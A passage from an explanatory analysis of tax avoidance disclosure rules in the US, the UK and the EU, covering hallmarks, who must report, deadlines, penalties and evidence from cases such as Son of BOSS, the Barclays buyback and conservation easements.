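The three regimes would treat Son of BOSS quite differently if a promoter offered it today as a new scheme, the law still had the gap it exploited, and no authority had named it.

In the United States, the loss category would catch the Ervin brothers, who each claimed almost $15 million against a threshold of $2 million. Offsetting gains do not count, so their real gains would not bring them below it. The taxpayer in the worked example, with a loss of $990,000, would fall well short of the threshold. Until the IRS listed the scheme, that deal would be reportable only if the adviser required secrecy and charged a large enough fee, or agreed to a refundable or contingent fee. A careful promoter could avoid all of these terms. Once the IRS listed the scheme, it would be reportable regardless of the size of the loss.

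The UK rules would catch both the large deal and the small one. A promoter would want to keep such a scheme from HMRC. Arthur Andersen's estimated fees work out at nearly $1.5 million per option spread, which is hard to explain by hours worked. The scheme also fits the loss hallmark, because HMRC says losses are the main benefit whenever the tax relief is worth more than the money an investor really puts at risk. Here the relief is worth almost twenty times as much.

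Although the scheme centres on options, the financial products hallmark might not cover it. Derivatives count under that hallmark only if a company holds them, so an individual who bought the options directly would fall outside it. This would not matter in practice, because a scheme needs to meet only one hallmark. It could matter if the individual had invented the scheme alone, because the UK loss hallmark requires a promoter and, without one, the secrecy and fee hallmarks cover only larger businesses.

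To be reportable under DAC6, a scheme must first be cross-border. If the taxpayer, the partnership and the bank selling the options were all French and did everything in France, nobody would have to report the deal, however artificial it was. If the bank were Irish, the deal would probably count as cross-border, although that depends on whether the bank is a "participant", a term the directive does not define.

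The scheme would easily meet the main benefit test, but it would also have to match a hallmark. A fee set as a share of the tax saved would match one, as would standardised documents. If the promoter charged a flat fee and tailored the documents, the best remaining candidate would be the group B hallmark for circular transactions, which refers to transactions that "offset or cancel each other". The two options nearly cancel out, but the hallmark also refers to funds making a round trip, and a lawyer could argue that buying one option and selling another is not a round trip.

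### Narrow tests and broad tests

Precise tests are easier to apply, but also easier to design around. A promoter who knows that the US threshold is $2 million can sell losses of $1.9 million, and one who knows that a confidentiality clause can trigger reporting under DAC6 can leave the clause out. HMRC's *AHP3400* tells inspectors that they may find avoidance that fits no hallmark and that taxpayers have therefore, "quite correctly", not disclosed.

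Broad tests also cover ordinary business decisions. For example, a German manufacturer might move most of its production to a sister company in Poland because wages are lower there, cutting its projected annual profit over the next three years from €20 million to €8 million. A hallmark in group E covers such transfers between related companies if they reduce the transferring company's projected profit, before interest and tax, by more than half. The main benefit test does not apply, so someone must report the move even if it saves no tax. The report would look to a tax authority much like one about a company that had moved only its profits.

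The UK's financial products hallmark has a similar problem. Tax Journal's *DOTAS where are we now* (2017) warned advisers to look closely at transactions that involve a financial product, even when tax is not the reason for them. Most of these checks presumably end without a report, but somebody has to pay for them.

Governments try to reduce this burden by saying what people need not report. HMRC's guidance gives examples, such as ordinary investments in start-ups that qualify for a tax relief, and the OECD recommended lists of exempt regimes and outcomes for cross-border rules. When the UK was preparing to apply DAC6, HMRC also took the view that there is no "tax advantage" if the result matches what lawmakers intended, as with pensions. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright welcomed the examples in its briefing *DAC 6 UK implementation of the new EU tax disclosure rules consultation*, but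 still found many hallmarks open to extremely broad interpretation. Relying on lawmakers' intent also brings back some of the uncertainty that hallmarks were supposed to avoid, because people who use a loophole often disagree with the authority about what lawmakers intended.

Several countries have broadened their tests. Canada, for example, used to require a report only if a transaction had at least two of three features: a fee tied to the tax result, confidentiality and contractual protection. Since June 2023, one feature has been enough, as the OECD recommends, and obtaining a tax benefit need only be one of the transaction's main purposes. The same reform let the Canadian government name particular transactions that must be reported, as the IRS does.

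According to Mazars' *HMRC guidance on indirect taxes DOTAS obligations applicable from 1 January 2018* (2018), the UK replaced its earlier use of named schemes in value added tax with new rules that were based on hallmarks and covered more taxes.

The United States has also removed tests. In 2004 it still required reports of large differences between a company's accounting profit and its taxable income, and of certain deals involving assets the taxpayer held only briefly, but it has since dropped both categories. HMRC likewise expects its hallmarks to change as the market does, and DAC6 requires the EU to re-examine its list every two years.

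## Who must report, by when, and with what penalty

When a scheme meets a hallmark, someone must describe it to the tax authority. In the United Kingdom this is normally the promoter, who has five working days to do so. The client who uses the scheme reports later, usually by entering just an eight-digit number on a tax return.

### One scheme from first sale to tax return

Suppose a UK firm designs a reportable income tax scheme. On Monday 2 March 2026, it emails a business owner about the tax the scheme would save. According to HMRC's guidance, the time limit for reporting the scheme starts with this email if the firm hopes to supply the scheme itself and the design is complete enough for a client to use without major changes. The time limit starts even if the email doesn't explain how the scheme works, or if the scheme includes a loan and the firm hasn't yet found a lender. Parliament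 added this trigger, called a "firm approach", in 2011 because HMRC was concerned that it was learning about schemes too late.

The firm must report by 9 March. The report must give the firm's name and address, the scheme's name, the hallmarks the scheme meets, its steps, and the tax provisions that are supposed to produce the saving. An HMRC officer must be able to understand from the report how the scheme works. The firm doesn't have to name its client yet.

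HMRC has 90 days to issue a scheme reference number. Say it does so on 1 April, and the owner signs the first contract on 20 April with the firm's knowledge. The remaining deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | Firm | Gives the owner the reference number |
| 30 May 2026, if the number arrives on 20 May | Owner | Gives the firm a taxpayer reference and National Insurance number |
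| 30 July 2026 | Firm | Sends HMRC its client list for April to June |
| 31 January 2028 | Owner | Enters the reference number on the 2026–27 tax return |

HMRC therefore learns how the scheme works almost two years before the owner's return is due. The owner must enter the number in the boxes provided every year until the tax advantage ends. A note elsewhere on the return doesn't count. HMRC can use the client list to look for users who left the number out.

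HMRC can also issue a reference number for a scheme that nobody has reported. It first gives the suspected promoters 30 days to show that they had no duty to report. If HMRC isn't persuaded, it has a year to issue the number. Promoters and suppliers who receive the number must pass it to their clients, even while an appeal is pending.

### Why the promoter reports first

If the firm sells its scheme to 200 people, HMRC receives one explanation and a list of 200 names. Without the promoter's report, it would need 200 explanations from people who may not fully understand what they bought. The promoter also knows about the scheme before anyone uses it. The firm doesn't have to report again when it adapts the scheme slightly for a new client, unless the changes would make its earlier report misleading. When several promoters sell the same scheme, one report can cover them all.

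If only promoters have to report, the tax authority learns nothing when they keep quiet. The Tax Justice Network describes a 2022 guide to nine countries' rules that recommends that both promoters and taxpayers report. In the United States, taxpayers describe the transaction on a form attached to their return, even if their adviser has already reported it, so the IRS can find out from either one.

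### Promoters, material advisors and intermediaries

A UK **promoter** is someone who, as part of a business that provides tax services or as a bank or securities house, helps to design a scheme, makes a firm approach, makes the scheme available to others, or organises or manages its use. Tribunals have read this broadly. In a 2022 case against two companies called Smartpay, the judge held that tax services need be only one element of the business, and that clients need not pay for them. One company argued that it had only acted as the other's agent, but the judge still found it responsible for organising the scheme, because "responsible" here means answerable and does not require control.

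The UK rules exempt some people who help design a scheme. A law firm can tell a promoter whether two companies count as "connected" under tax law without becoming a promoter itself, but it may become one if it looks for ways to exploit the definition. Someone who could not reasonably have known enough to recognise or report the scheme is also exempt. An introducer, who only advertises a scheme and passes clients to the promoter, has no duty to report it, although HMRC can demand the promoter's name.

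The US definition depends on money. Under a regulation from the Internal Revenue Service (2022), an adviser becomes a **material advisor** when three conditions hold, in any order:

- The adviser makes a "tax statement", which is any spoken or written statement about a tax aspect that makes the transaction reportable. Insurance that pays out if the tax benefit fails also counts.
- The adviser earns, or expects to earn, more than a threshold amount from the transaction. The threshold is $50,000 if nearly all the tax benefits go to individuals and $250,000 otherwise. For listed transactions it falls to $10,000 and $25,000.
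- The client enters into the transaction.

All fees for the transaction count towards the threshold, including fees for drafting documents or non-tax advice, but money that someone earns as a party to the deal does not. AIG, which bought and sold the Ervin brothers' options, would not have become a material advisor through its trading profit alone. The adviser must also reach the threshold on a single transaction, so a business that earns small fees from many deals may never have to report.

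In the EU, DAC6 defines an **intermediary** as anyone who designs, markets or organises a reportable cross-border arrangement, makes it available, or manages its implementation. The term also covers anyone who helps or advises on these tasks and knows, or should reasonably know, what they are helping with. These helpers can avoid the duty to report by showing that they did not know and had no reason to. For example, a bank that makes an ordinary loan may not know that the borrower will use the money in a tax scheme. An intermediary must also have a link to the EU, such as residence or membership of a professional body there. Unlike the US rule, this definition has no minimum fee, which could matter for a cheap AI service if its supplier fits any of these definitions.

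| | United Kingdom | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports first | Promoter | Material advisor | Intermediary |
| Minimum fee | None | $10,000 to $250,000 | None |
| What starts the clock | A firm approach, making the scheme available, or learning of a client's first transaction, whichever comes first | The last of the three conditions | The scheme is available or ready to use, or someone takes the first step, whichever comes first |
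| Time to report | 5 working days | Until the end of the month after the calendar quarter | 30 days |
| Client names | Sent every quarter | Kept on a list that the IRS can request | Included in the report |

In the US, an adviser whose client signs on 2 January has until 30 April to report, and has no duty to report before the client signs. A promoter could therefore advertise a new scheme for months without telling the IRS. In the UK, the promoter would have to report after the first email to a potential client.

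In the EU, helpers have 30 days to report, starting the day after they give their help or advice. Intermediaries who sell a ready-made arrangement must also update their report every three months, for example with the names of new clients.

A US material advisor reports on Form 8918, which must describe the deal's structure and expected tax benefits and name any other material advisors they know of. The form is incomplete if the adviser promises to provide details later. The Internal Revenue Service then issues a number for the adviser to pass on to clients. An adviser who is unsure whether a deal is reportable may file a "protective" disclosure. UK law has no such option, so a cautious UK adviser has to decide whether the duty applies.

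### When the user has to report

A company's tax department may devise a scheme for the company's own use, without a promoter. Tax lawyers call this an in-house scheme. In the UK, the company itself must report it within 30 days of the first transaction, weekends included. It does not have to report a scheme it never uses. HMRC expects large organisations to have a system for spotting reportable schemes, but accepts that a scheme may occasionally be found only in the year-end audit. The company must then report it at once and explain the delay.

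For income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax, this in-house duty generally covers only large businesses. A small company that devises its own scheme usually has nothing to report, but if it buys the same scheme from a promoter, it must put a reference number on its return. Inheritance tax and stamp duty on land have no exemption for small users. DAC6 has none either, and it requires the taxpayer to report a cross-border arrangement within 30 days if no intermediary has to.

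The duty to report also moves to the client when the promoter is a lawyer whose professional privilege prevents a full report, unless the client waives the privilege. In the UK, the client then normally has five working days from the first transaction to report.

UK law requires foreign promoters to report. If a foreign promoter doesn't, and nobody in the UK acts as a promoter of the scheme, the client must report within five working days of the first transaction. If an employee of the foreign promoter lives in the UK and does a promoter's work there, that employee must report and is personally liable for the penalties.

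Requiring the client to report gives the tax authority someone it can reach, but it may not deter the promoter. Noked and Marcone point out that governments have little power to investigate or punish advisers abroad, and the adviser's own government may not care about another country's lost revenue. They propose a worldwide standard under which advisers would report to their home tax authority, which would pass the information to the other countries concerned. If a country refused to join, the participating governments would deal directly with its advisers, much as a US law makes foreign banks report their American customers or face penalties.

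### Penalties compared with fees

A promoter who stays silent can keep collecting fees until officials find the scheme, so a penalty must be large compared with those fees to have much effect. DAC6 lets each member state set the amounts and requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

In the UK, the maximum penalty for a late report is £600 a day, according to HMRC's 2025 guidance and RegFollower's (2026) summary of the May 2026 version. A year's delay would cost at most £219,000. Suppose the firm in the example saves each of its 200 clients £40,000 and charges a quarter of the saving, as EDF Tax did. Its fees would total £2 million, about nine times that penalty.

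The law allows a penalty of up to £1 million when the daily amounts would be too low to deter promoters. The daily maximum rises to £5,000 if a promoter still has not reported ten working days after a tribunal ordered it to.

The number of clients does not multiply the daily penalty. In *HMRC v Root2*, the Upper Tribunal decided that a promoter had to report only once, on learning of the first client's transaction, and not again for every client. For a firm with 200 clients, a separate duty for each client could have meant penalties of up to £120,000 a day.

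A promoter with a reasonable excuse for not disclosing a scheme owes no penalty, and HMRC accepts reasonable grounds for thinking the scheme was not reportable as an excuse. A lawyer's opinion that the scheme was not reportable is not enough on its own. HMRC considers whether the lawyer had the full facts and explained why the scheme did not meet the legal tests. If a tribunal orders disclosure, doubt about the duty stops counting as an excuse after ten working days.

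Until recently HMRC had to ask a tribunal to impose these penalties on promoters. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) proposed letting the agency issue them itself. It has had that power since 18 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). The change does not necessarily make penalties easier to collect. Tax Journal reports that a tribunal imposed the maximum £1 million on Industria Umbrella Ltd, a company in liquidation.

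UK users who leave out a scheme's reference number owe £5,000 per scheme the first time, £7,500 the second time within three years and £10,000 after that. Before March 2015, the first penalty was £100.

Under section 6707A of the US tax code, a taxpayer who fails to report owes a penalty of 75 percent of the tax saved. For an individual, the minimum is $5,000 and the maximum is $100,000 for a listed transaction or $10,000 for any other reportable transaction. The table shows the penalty for the taxpayer in the Son of BOSS example and for an individual with a loss of $14.85 million, roughly what each Ervin brother claimed. Both pay tax at 20 percent.

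| | Tax saved | 75 percent of it | Penalty after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $990,000, listed | $198,000 | $148,500 | $100,000 |
| Loss of $14.85 million, listed | $2,970,000 | $2,227,500 | $100,000 |
| Loss of $14.85 million, not listed | $2,970,000 | $2,227,500 | $10,000 |

The penalty equals about half of the smaller tax saving but only 3 percent of the larger one, and it is due even if the saving turns out to be lawful. Wealthy taxpayers have a stronger reason to report because of a separate penalty that applies if the saving is disallowed. That penalty is generally 20 percent of the unpaid tax if they disclosed the transaction and 30 percent if they did not. On $2.97 million of unpaid tax, failing to disclose would cost an extra $297,000.

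A material advisor's penalty for failing to report depends heavily on whether the IRS has listed the scheme. For a listed transaction, the advisor owes $200,000 or half the fees, whichever is more, and the share rises to 75 percent if the failure was intentional. Under today's rules, if the IRS had already listed Arthur Andersen's scheme, a single failure to report could have cost the firm $7.35 million of its estimated $14.7 million in fees, or about $11 million if intentional. For a reportable but unlisted scheme, the penalty is $50,000, about a third of one percent of those fees. The deterrent is therefore weakest for new schemes, which the IRS most needs to hear about.

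## What tax authorities did with the reports, and what they gained

In February 2012 the British government closed two loopholes after the bank Barclays told HMRC that it was using them. The case shows how a report can lead to a new law within weeks, and why a company might regret reporting.

### The Barclays debt buyback

A company that borrowed £100 and later buys the debt back for £80 has gained £20, and British law normally taxes that gain. But companies in the same group can cancel debts among themselves without tax. A group could therefore try to avoid the tax by having a subsidiary buy the debt from outside investors for £80 and then cancel it. Lawmakers had foreseen this, so the law taxed the £20 as soon as a connected company bought the debt at a discount.

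A different rule applied if the buyer was independent at first and joined the group later. It taxed only the fall in value that the buyer had already recorded in its accounts, and a buyer that had just paid the market price had none to record. According to HMRC's explanation, which Tax Journal reported, the scheme used this gap.

| Who buys the £100 debt for £80 | What the law taxed | Taxable gain |
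|---|---|---|
| The borrower itself | The gain on the buyback | £20 |
| A company already in the borrower's group | The discount, at the time of purchase | £20 |
| An independent company that then joins the group and cancels the debt | Any loss the buyer recorded before joining | £0 |

Barclays did not publish the details of its deal, but the law firm Ashurst suggested how such a deal might work. A charitable trust would own the company that bought the debt, which would make the buyer independent on paper. The trust would have the right to sell that company to the borrower for a small profit.

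On 5 December 2011, Barclays moved to buy back £3.7 billion of its debt for up to £2.5 billion. Tax on the gain of about £1.2 billion would have been roughly £300 million. On 27 February 2012, Gauke (2012), a Treasury minister, announced that the government was changing the law. The change took effect that day and also applied to debt bought back since 1 December 2011, so Barclays had to pay the tax.

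The government had promised to make tax changes retroactive only in "wholly exceptional" cases. Gauke justified this one by citing the amount of tax involved and the scheme's history. In 2009, the previous government had blocked an earlier version, which misused an exemption for companies in financial trouble, and had said it expected companies to pay tax on such gains.

The second Barclays scheme used the rules for investment funds to claim repayments of tax that nobody had paid. New regulations blocked it from 27 February. Gauke said that acting against both schemes secured more than half a billion pounds in tax. Accountancy Age's *Barclays' 'aggressive' £500m avoidance scheme blocked* reported that Barclays thought the true figure was below £200 million.

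The twelve weeks run from the buyback. The government did not announce the date of the report to HMRC, which said only that it had "recently" received a disclosure under DOTAS. Bob Diamond, the bank's chief executive, called the disclosure voluntary in a letter to the chairman of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Tax Journal reported. He wrote that other companies had used a similar treatment, that the bank's advisers thought HMRC must know about it, and that Barclays was the only taxpayer to have come forward.

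Newspaper sources said eight other organisations had similar schemes. If they were right, HMRC learned from one organisation about a practice used by nine. The one that came forward also attracted the bad publicity. The government did not name the bank, but the press soon did, and Barclays then confirmed it was the bank (Reuters, 2012). Any company that had completed the same kind of deal before 1 December escaped the retroactive change.

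Ashurst thought the new law was broad enough to interfere with ordinary corporate restructurings, and the barrister David Southern objected that it taxed a transaction that never took place. Lawmakers who act within weeks have little time to hear such objections before passing a law.

### A changed law takes days, a tax bill takes years

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for the UK Parliament, describes a faster case in *Tax avoidance* (2012). On 5 March 2012, HMRC received a report of a scheme that used a property business to create artificial losses, which wealthy people could deduct from their other income. Eight days later, ministers announced a law against it that applied from that day. HMRC estimated that tens of millions of pounds were already at risk, and that the total would have become much larger without the law.

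The new law didn't affect people who had used the scheme before 13 March, so HMRC still had to challenge them individually. That takes far longer, as the history of another scheme shows. In that scheme, an employer paid money into a trust, which lent it to employees who were never going to repay it.

| Date | What HMRC did about the trust scheme |
|---|---|
| July 2007 | Received the DOTAS report |
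| September 2008 | Began enquiries into users' tax returns |
| February 2011 | Began preparing a test case |
| May 2012 | Decided to prepare two more |
| 2013 | Expected the first tribunal hearings |

A report describes a plan, but HMRC has to prove what each person did before it can collect tax. It normally waits for the users' returns, then gathers documents, and often goes to court. In July 2011 it received a report of a loan scheme for contractors. It published a warning the next month and invited some users to a meeting, but none came. HMRC could not estimate the number of users, about 1,500, until it received an employer's annual return in May 2012.

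Users keep the disputed money until their case is resolved, although they owe interest if they lose. In August 2012, HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, most of them one to five years old. Few cases reached a judgment, but HMRC won 51 of the 60 that did between April 2010 and October 2012. But many users would not settle just because someone else had lost, and HMRC could not always apply a ruling to similar cases.

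Changing the law is quicker. The National Audit Office counted 93 anti-avoidance changes to tax law between 2004 and 2012, or about one for every 25 schemes disclosed, though it cautioned that Parliament might have made some of them without any report. But narrow changes make tax law longer and can open new gaps. When Parliament acted against artificial partnership losses in March 2007, promoters moved on to schemes based on interest payments, which had put £1.1 billion of tax at risk by 2012. The Barclays buyback was also a way around an earlier fix. HMRC has therefore sometimes preferred broader laws that state a principle and cover a whole family of schemes.

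### How much tax the reports brought in

In 2009, HMRC tried to estimate how much tax DOTAS brought in that it would otherwise have missed. Its staff considered which challenges to avoidance schemes would not have happened without a report, and how much time and work the reports had saved in the others. They estimated the amount at between £225 million and £650 million a year.

The range is wide because HMRC, which was assessing its own programme, had to judge what would have happened without the reports. Single cases also matter a great deal, as the tax on the Barclays buyback alone was more than the lower figure for a whole year. But the method covered challenges to schemes already in use, so it may have left out the tax that lawmakers protected by closing a loophole before more people found it.

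Nobody can compare these gains with their cost. HMRC did not record what it spent on fighting avoidance, and the National Audit Office concluded that HMRC could not show that its strategy against marketed schemes was value for money. The estimate did not cover the costs to promoters and their clients.

HMRC also asked its project managers how much of the avoidance they knew about had come to light through DOTAS, and they put it at 46 percent of the tax at risk. Much of the rest fell outside the rules. HMRC learned of other schemes from its own analysis of tax returns, from rival promoters, and from taxpayers who asked about a scheme before buying it. It also assigned a manager to each of the largest businesses and wealthiest individuals, and these taxpayers often raised their plans with the manager in advance.

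Tax lost to avoidance has fallen a good deal since DOTAS began. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) put the annual loss from schemes sold to individuals at about £0.5 billion, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06. These estimates are rough. Three months later, after a change of method, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) put the loss from marketed schemes at £0.2 billion for 2023–24. It put the loss from all avoidance at £0.7 billion, about 1 percent of the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people should pay and what HMRC collects. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimated the whole gap at £59.2 billion for 2024–25, so error, carelessness and evasion now cost the UK far more than avoidance.

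### Why British disclosures fell

Promoters report far fewer schemes than they used to. HMRC's *Section 7* (2020), part of a publication about schemes that disguise pay as loans, shows how many new schemes received a reference number each year.

| Tax year | New schemes | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 503 | DOTAS begins |
| 2005–06 | 607 | |
| 2006–07 | 346 | General hallmarks added |
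| 2007–08 | 277 | |
| 2008–09 | 130 | |
| 2009–10 | 177 | |
| 2010–11 | 118 | Earlier deadline, higher penalties |
| 2011–12 | 129 | |
| 2012–13 | 77 | |
| 2013–14 | 38 | General anti-abuse rule |
| 2014–15 | 9 | Power to demand disputed tax upfront |
| 2015–16 | 13 | |
| 2016–17 | 13 | |
| 2017–18 | 15 | |
| 2018–19 | 16 | |

Most of the fall came before either of the two later powers was introduced. The number dropped by almost 80 percent between 2005–06 and 2008–09, even though the government widened the rules during that period. Disclosure may have contributed to the fall. Most of the tax advisers and experts the National Audit Office consulted said that changes in the law had reduced the opportunities for avoidance, and that the large accountancy firms had become less active. The numbers for the first two years may also have been unusually high, because promoters had to describe products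 they had developed before disclosure was required.

The general anti-abuse rule of 2013 lets HMRC cancel the tax benefit of abusive arrangements even when they fit the wording of specific rules. Disclosures halved that year, but they had already fallen by 40 percent the year before, so the figures do not show whether the new rule contributed to the drop.

The 2014 power lets HMRC demand the disputed tax during the dispute, which removes the main advantage of a scheme that will eventually fail. HMRC can use it only if one of three conditions holds, one of which is that the scheme is notifiable under DOTAS. A promoter who reported a scheme therefore exposed every client to an immediate bill. In the first year, disclosures fell from 38 to 9. None of the 9 was one of the disguised-pay schemes that HMRC was most concerned about, although promoters had reported 26 of those in 2011–12 alone. HMRC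 believes the new power caused the fall.

This would have been good news if people had stopped using schemes, but HMRC says the number of users stayed about the same. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* (2022) reports 26,000 individual users in 2014–15 and 28,000 in 2016–17. The figure then jumped to 44,000, mainly because HMRC had become better at finding users, and fell to 31,000 by 2020–21. It was about 36,000 in 2022–23. The upfront payments may well have been worth having, but because of them HMRC lost much of the information that DOTAS was supposed to provide.

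HMRC has tried to recover some of what it lost by using its power to number schemes that nobody has reported. It had registered 48 schemes this way by the end of 2024. It can use this power only when it already suspects that a scheme exists, so these entries give no early warning.

The schemes have changed as well. By 2020–21, about 99 percent of the market was disguised pay, like the loans in the Hyrax case. HMRC says these arrangements do not work, and the courts have agreed. Unlike the Barclays buyback, they do not depend on a newly found gap in the law. Lawmakers designed the disclosure system to reveal new loopholes, but it now mostly helps HMRC find people who bought schemes that do not work.

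### An American scheme that kept growing

In the United States, many investors joined one scheme even after the IRS had put it on its list. A landowner who donates a conservation easement, a permanent promise to a conservation charity not to build on a piece of land, can deduct the resulting loss in the land's value. Promoters sold shares in a partnership that owned land, obtained an inflated valuation of what could have been built there, and divided the deduction among the investors. An investor with no interest in conservation could put in $100,000, receive a $400,000 deduction, and save $160,000 in tax at a 40 percent rate, for a profit of $60,000.

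In 2014 taxpayers deducted $3.2 billion for conservation easements of all kinds, three times as much as the year before, according to the Brookings Institution. The IRS made the syndicated version a listed transaction in December 2016.

The number of conservation easement deals kept rising, and deductions rose year after year. When the IRS (2020) sent the Senate Finance Committee new figures, Senator Ron Wyden noted that transactions had increased "even after the IRS flagged them as potential tax shelters" (quoted in Tax Notes, *IRS Data Show Increase in Conservation Easement Transactions*, 2020). Some of the growth might reflect more complete reporting, since listing a scheme makes it more visible, but the senators took the growth to be real.

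The reports helped the IRS find the deals and choose whom to audit, but the duty to report did not deter investors. *Charitable Conservation Easements Remain Under Attack*, an article by the tax law firm Freeman Law, cites accounts that the IRS audited more than 80 percent of the main partnerships involved, an exceptionally high rate. Courts later rejected many of the deductions and often allowed only a small fraction of the amount claimed, according to the IRS's *Conservation easements*.

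One reason may be that the abuse depended on how the land was valued rather than on a legal trick. Congress wanted people to have the deduction itself, so the IRS could not end the scheme with a quick change of wording, as the British government did with the property losses. It had to dispute the value of one piece of land after another, and promoters could keep selling deals in the meantime.

The IRS also had trouble learning from its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended better data in *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011). According to the Center for Public Integrity (2011), a journalism organisation, the auditors looked at 130 investigations of promoters that the IRS had dropped in 2009. In 33 cases, the files did not contain enough documentation to analyse. In two-thirds of the other 97, the IRS had stopped because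 the people concerned were not actively promoting an abusive scheme or because it could not gather enough evidence for a penalty.

The scale of the problem was uncertain too. The IRS had estimated in 2006 that abusive schemes involved about a million tax returns and between 11,000 and 15,000 promoters. GAO's *Tax-Law Enforcement* (2019), published eight years after the first report, again concluded that the IRS could make better use of data it already had, this time to identify schemes involving charities and other tax-exempt bodies. Additional reports are of limited value if the IRS isn't fully using those it has.

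### Whether a duty to report deters avoidance

By 2012 DOTAS had not clearly shrunk the market for avoidance schemes. Promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and the National Audit Office saw no evidence that their use was falling. Between 2005 and 2011, the number of tax returns declaring a trust scheme of the kind described above rose from 73 to 1,606 a year, although HMRC was already investigating such schemes.

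The number of promoters has fallen since then. HMRC believed 50 to 100 were active in 2012 and now counts 20 to 30. *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024), by the British research group TaxWatch, notes that the count has stayed at 20 to 30 for several years, although HMRC keeps closing schemes down. New promoters apparently replace the old ones.

It is hard to tell how much of any change disclosure caused. Tax rates, public attitudes and the way companies are run all changed during the same years, and HMRC gained a series of new powers. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. The National Audit Office looked at eight other countries, of which only Canada, Ireland and the United States had disclosure rules at the time. New Zealand had none, yet marketed schemes were rare there. The auditors thought its penalties for promoting avoidance might be the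 reason. If so, a country can deter promoters without making them report.

The British rules arrived in stages, which could in principle allow a better test. The government extended DOTAS in 2005 to taxes on commercial property worth more than £5 million, in 2010 to taxes on homes worth more than £1 million, and in 2011 to inheritance tax. A researcher could compare how much avoidance of each tax changed after the extension with how much it changed for taxes whose rules stayed the same. But HMRC began to count disclosed schemes only once people had to disclose them, so the "before" figure is missing. The researcher would need an indirect measure, such as the property tax collected per pound of property sales.

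Falling numbers of reports are especially poor evidence of success, because promoters may have stopped selling schemes or only stopped reporting them. British disclosures fell after 2005 while large firms were leaving the market, and fell again in 2014 while the number of users hardly changed. Only the separate count of users shows that the second fall was not a success. Outsiders do not always have such a count. HMRC's *Tax avoidance and disclosure statistics*, which began in 2006, runs only to September 2014, and TaxWatch complained in 2024 that HMRC's figures on scheme users were long overdue.

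The British and American results do not fully apply to the EU. Under DAC6, a national authority shares the reports it receives with the other member states, so the country losing tax may learn about a scheme from abroad. If the scheme exploits a mismatch between two countries' laws, one government may have to wait for the other to act, or give up part of its own rules to close the gap. This makes a fix within eight days much harder than when a single parliament controls the whole rule.

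The duty to report tax avoidance schemes may now be weakening. In November 2026, Michel reported a decline in mandatory reporting, based on new data from the Corporate Tax Haven Index, and added that AI is creating new challenges for tax transparency. The index grades countries on their laws. The Tax Justice Network's *Reporting of Tax Avoidance Schemes* explains that this part of the index covers whether taxpayers and advisers must report schemes and whether companies must report uncertain tax positions, meaning tax savings for which they have set money aside in case the savings are disallowed. A worse score therefore means weaker rules, and does not show that companies are avoiding more tax or that promoters are breaking the rules that remain.

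## How promoters and taxpayers responded

American taxpayers rarely reported their tax shelters when they faced little penalty for not doing so. Before 2004, the IRS often received only hundreds of disclosure statements a year nationwide. Congress then introduced heavy penalties for failing to file, and by 2007, according to an IRS official, disclosures had risen by more than 7,300 percent. Many of the new reports described ordinary business deals. Blank (2009) argues in *Overcoming Overdisclosure* that tax authorities can miss a shelter because they receive too many reports as well as too few. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the main problem has been promoters who do not report at all.

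### How harmless deals filled the files

New York State alone received over 28,000 copies of federal statements for the tax years 2005 and 2006. Such totals do not show how many American reports were unnecessary, and Congress had wanted more reports. The best evidence of over-reporting comes from particular schemes, such as one that used a swap, a type of financial contract.

In this scheme, a taxpayer made regular payments to a partner for more than a year, and the partner made one large payment back at the end. The two sides fixed most of the final payment in advance but left a small part uncertain. The taxpayer deducted each regular payment immediately and counted none of the final payment as income until it arrived. The IRS listed the scheme in 2002.

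Investment funds routinely use a similar contract, the total return swap, for normal commercial purposes. Its final payment depends entirely on something uncertain, such as a share price. Taxpayers had to report anything "substantially similar" to a listed scheme, and according to Blank, they filed tens of thousands of unnecessary reports about these swaps and other harmless deals. The IRS took nearly four years to exempt the deals, and some taxpayers kept reporting them afterward.

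A tax shelter involving company sales caused similar problems. The owner of a company sold it to an intermediary with large tax losses. The intermediary quickly resold the company's property and used its losses to cancel the taxable gain. In one case, it held the company for less than ten minutes before disposing of the assets. After the IRS listed the scheme in 2001, people reported ordinary sales to charities and other tax-exempt buyers, because a seller cannot be sure what a buyer will do. In 2008 the IRS replaced its general description of the scheme with four objective factors. Some lawyers then recommended reporting even more sales, since a client whose deal met all four factors would have no excuse for not reporting it.

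Unnecessary reports take up officials' time when they describe complicated deals that officials can tell apart from tax shelters only by investigating and asking questions. Blank is not concerned with material that officials can discard at a glance, such as old annual reports. In 2006 an advisory council to the IRS wrote that reports had been "stacked in an office in Ogden waiting to be processed".

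### Why cautious and aggressive taxpayers both over-report

Blank attributes over-reporting to two groups with different motives. One group is cautious taxpayers, who do not use shelters but fear the penalty for failing to report a transaction. At the time, the penalty for an unreported listed transaction was $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a corporation, even if the taxpayer owed no extra tax. Large companies also had to disclose such penalties to their investors. Reporting a harmless deal only required filling in a form. One IRS official told taxpayers, "if I were in your shoes and I wasn't sure, I would disclose".

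The rules also gave cautious taxpayers a reason to report deals that the IRS had not yet listed. If the IRS later listed a scheme, earlier users had 90 days to report it, and a company might have to search years of records after the responsible manager had left. Some taxpayers preferred to file a protective report at the start.

Aggressive taxpayers may over-report to hide an abusive tax shelter. Suppose a company reports one such shelter and the IRS has time to examine ten of its reports. If the company adds 99 reports on harmless deals and the IRS picks ten at random, its chance of examining the shelter falls from 100 percent to 10 percent. The company has still complied with the law, so it avoids the penalty for not reporting. If the shelter is a listed transaction, reporting it also starts the time limit for an IRS challenge, which can run out three years after the company files its tax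 return but stays open if the company doesn't report.

The evidence for this second motive, deliberate hiding, is weaker. Blank documents the large number of harmless reports but illustrates hiding with an invented tax director, and concedes that nobody knows why some taxpayers kept reporting exempt swaps. Still, the incentive existed, and IRS officials drew attention to it each time they complained publicly about the number of reports.

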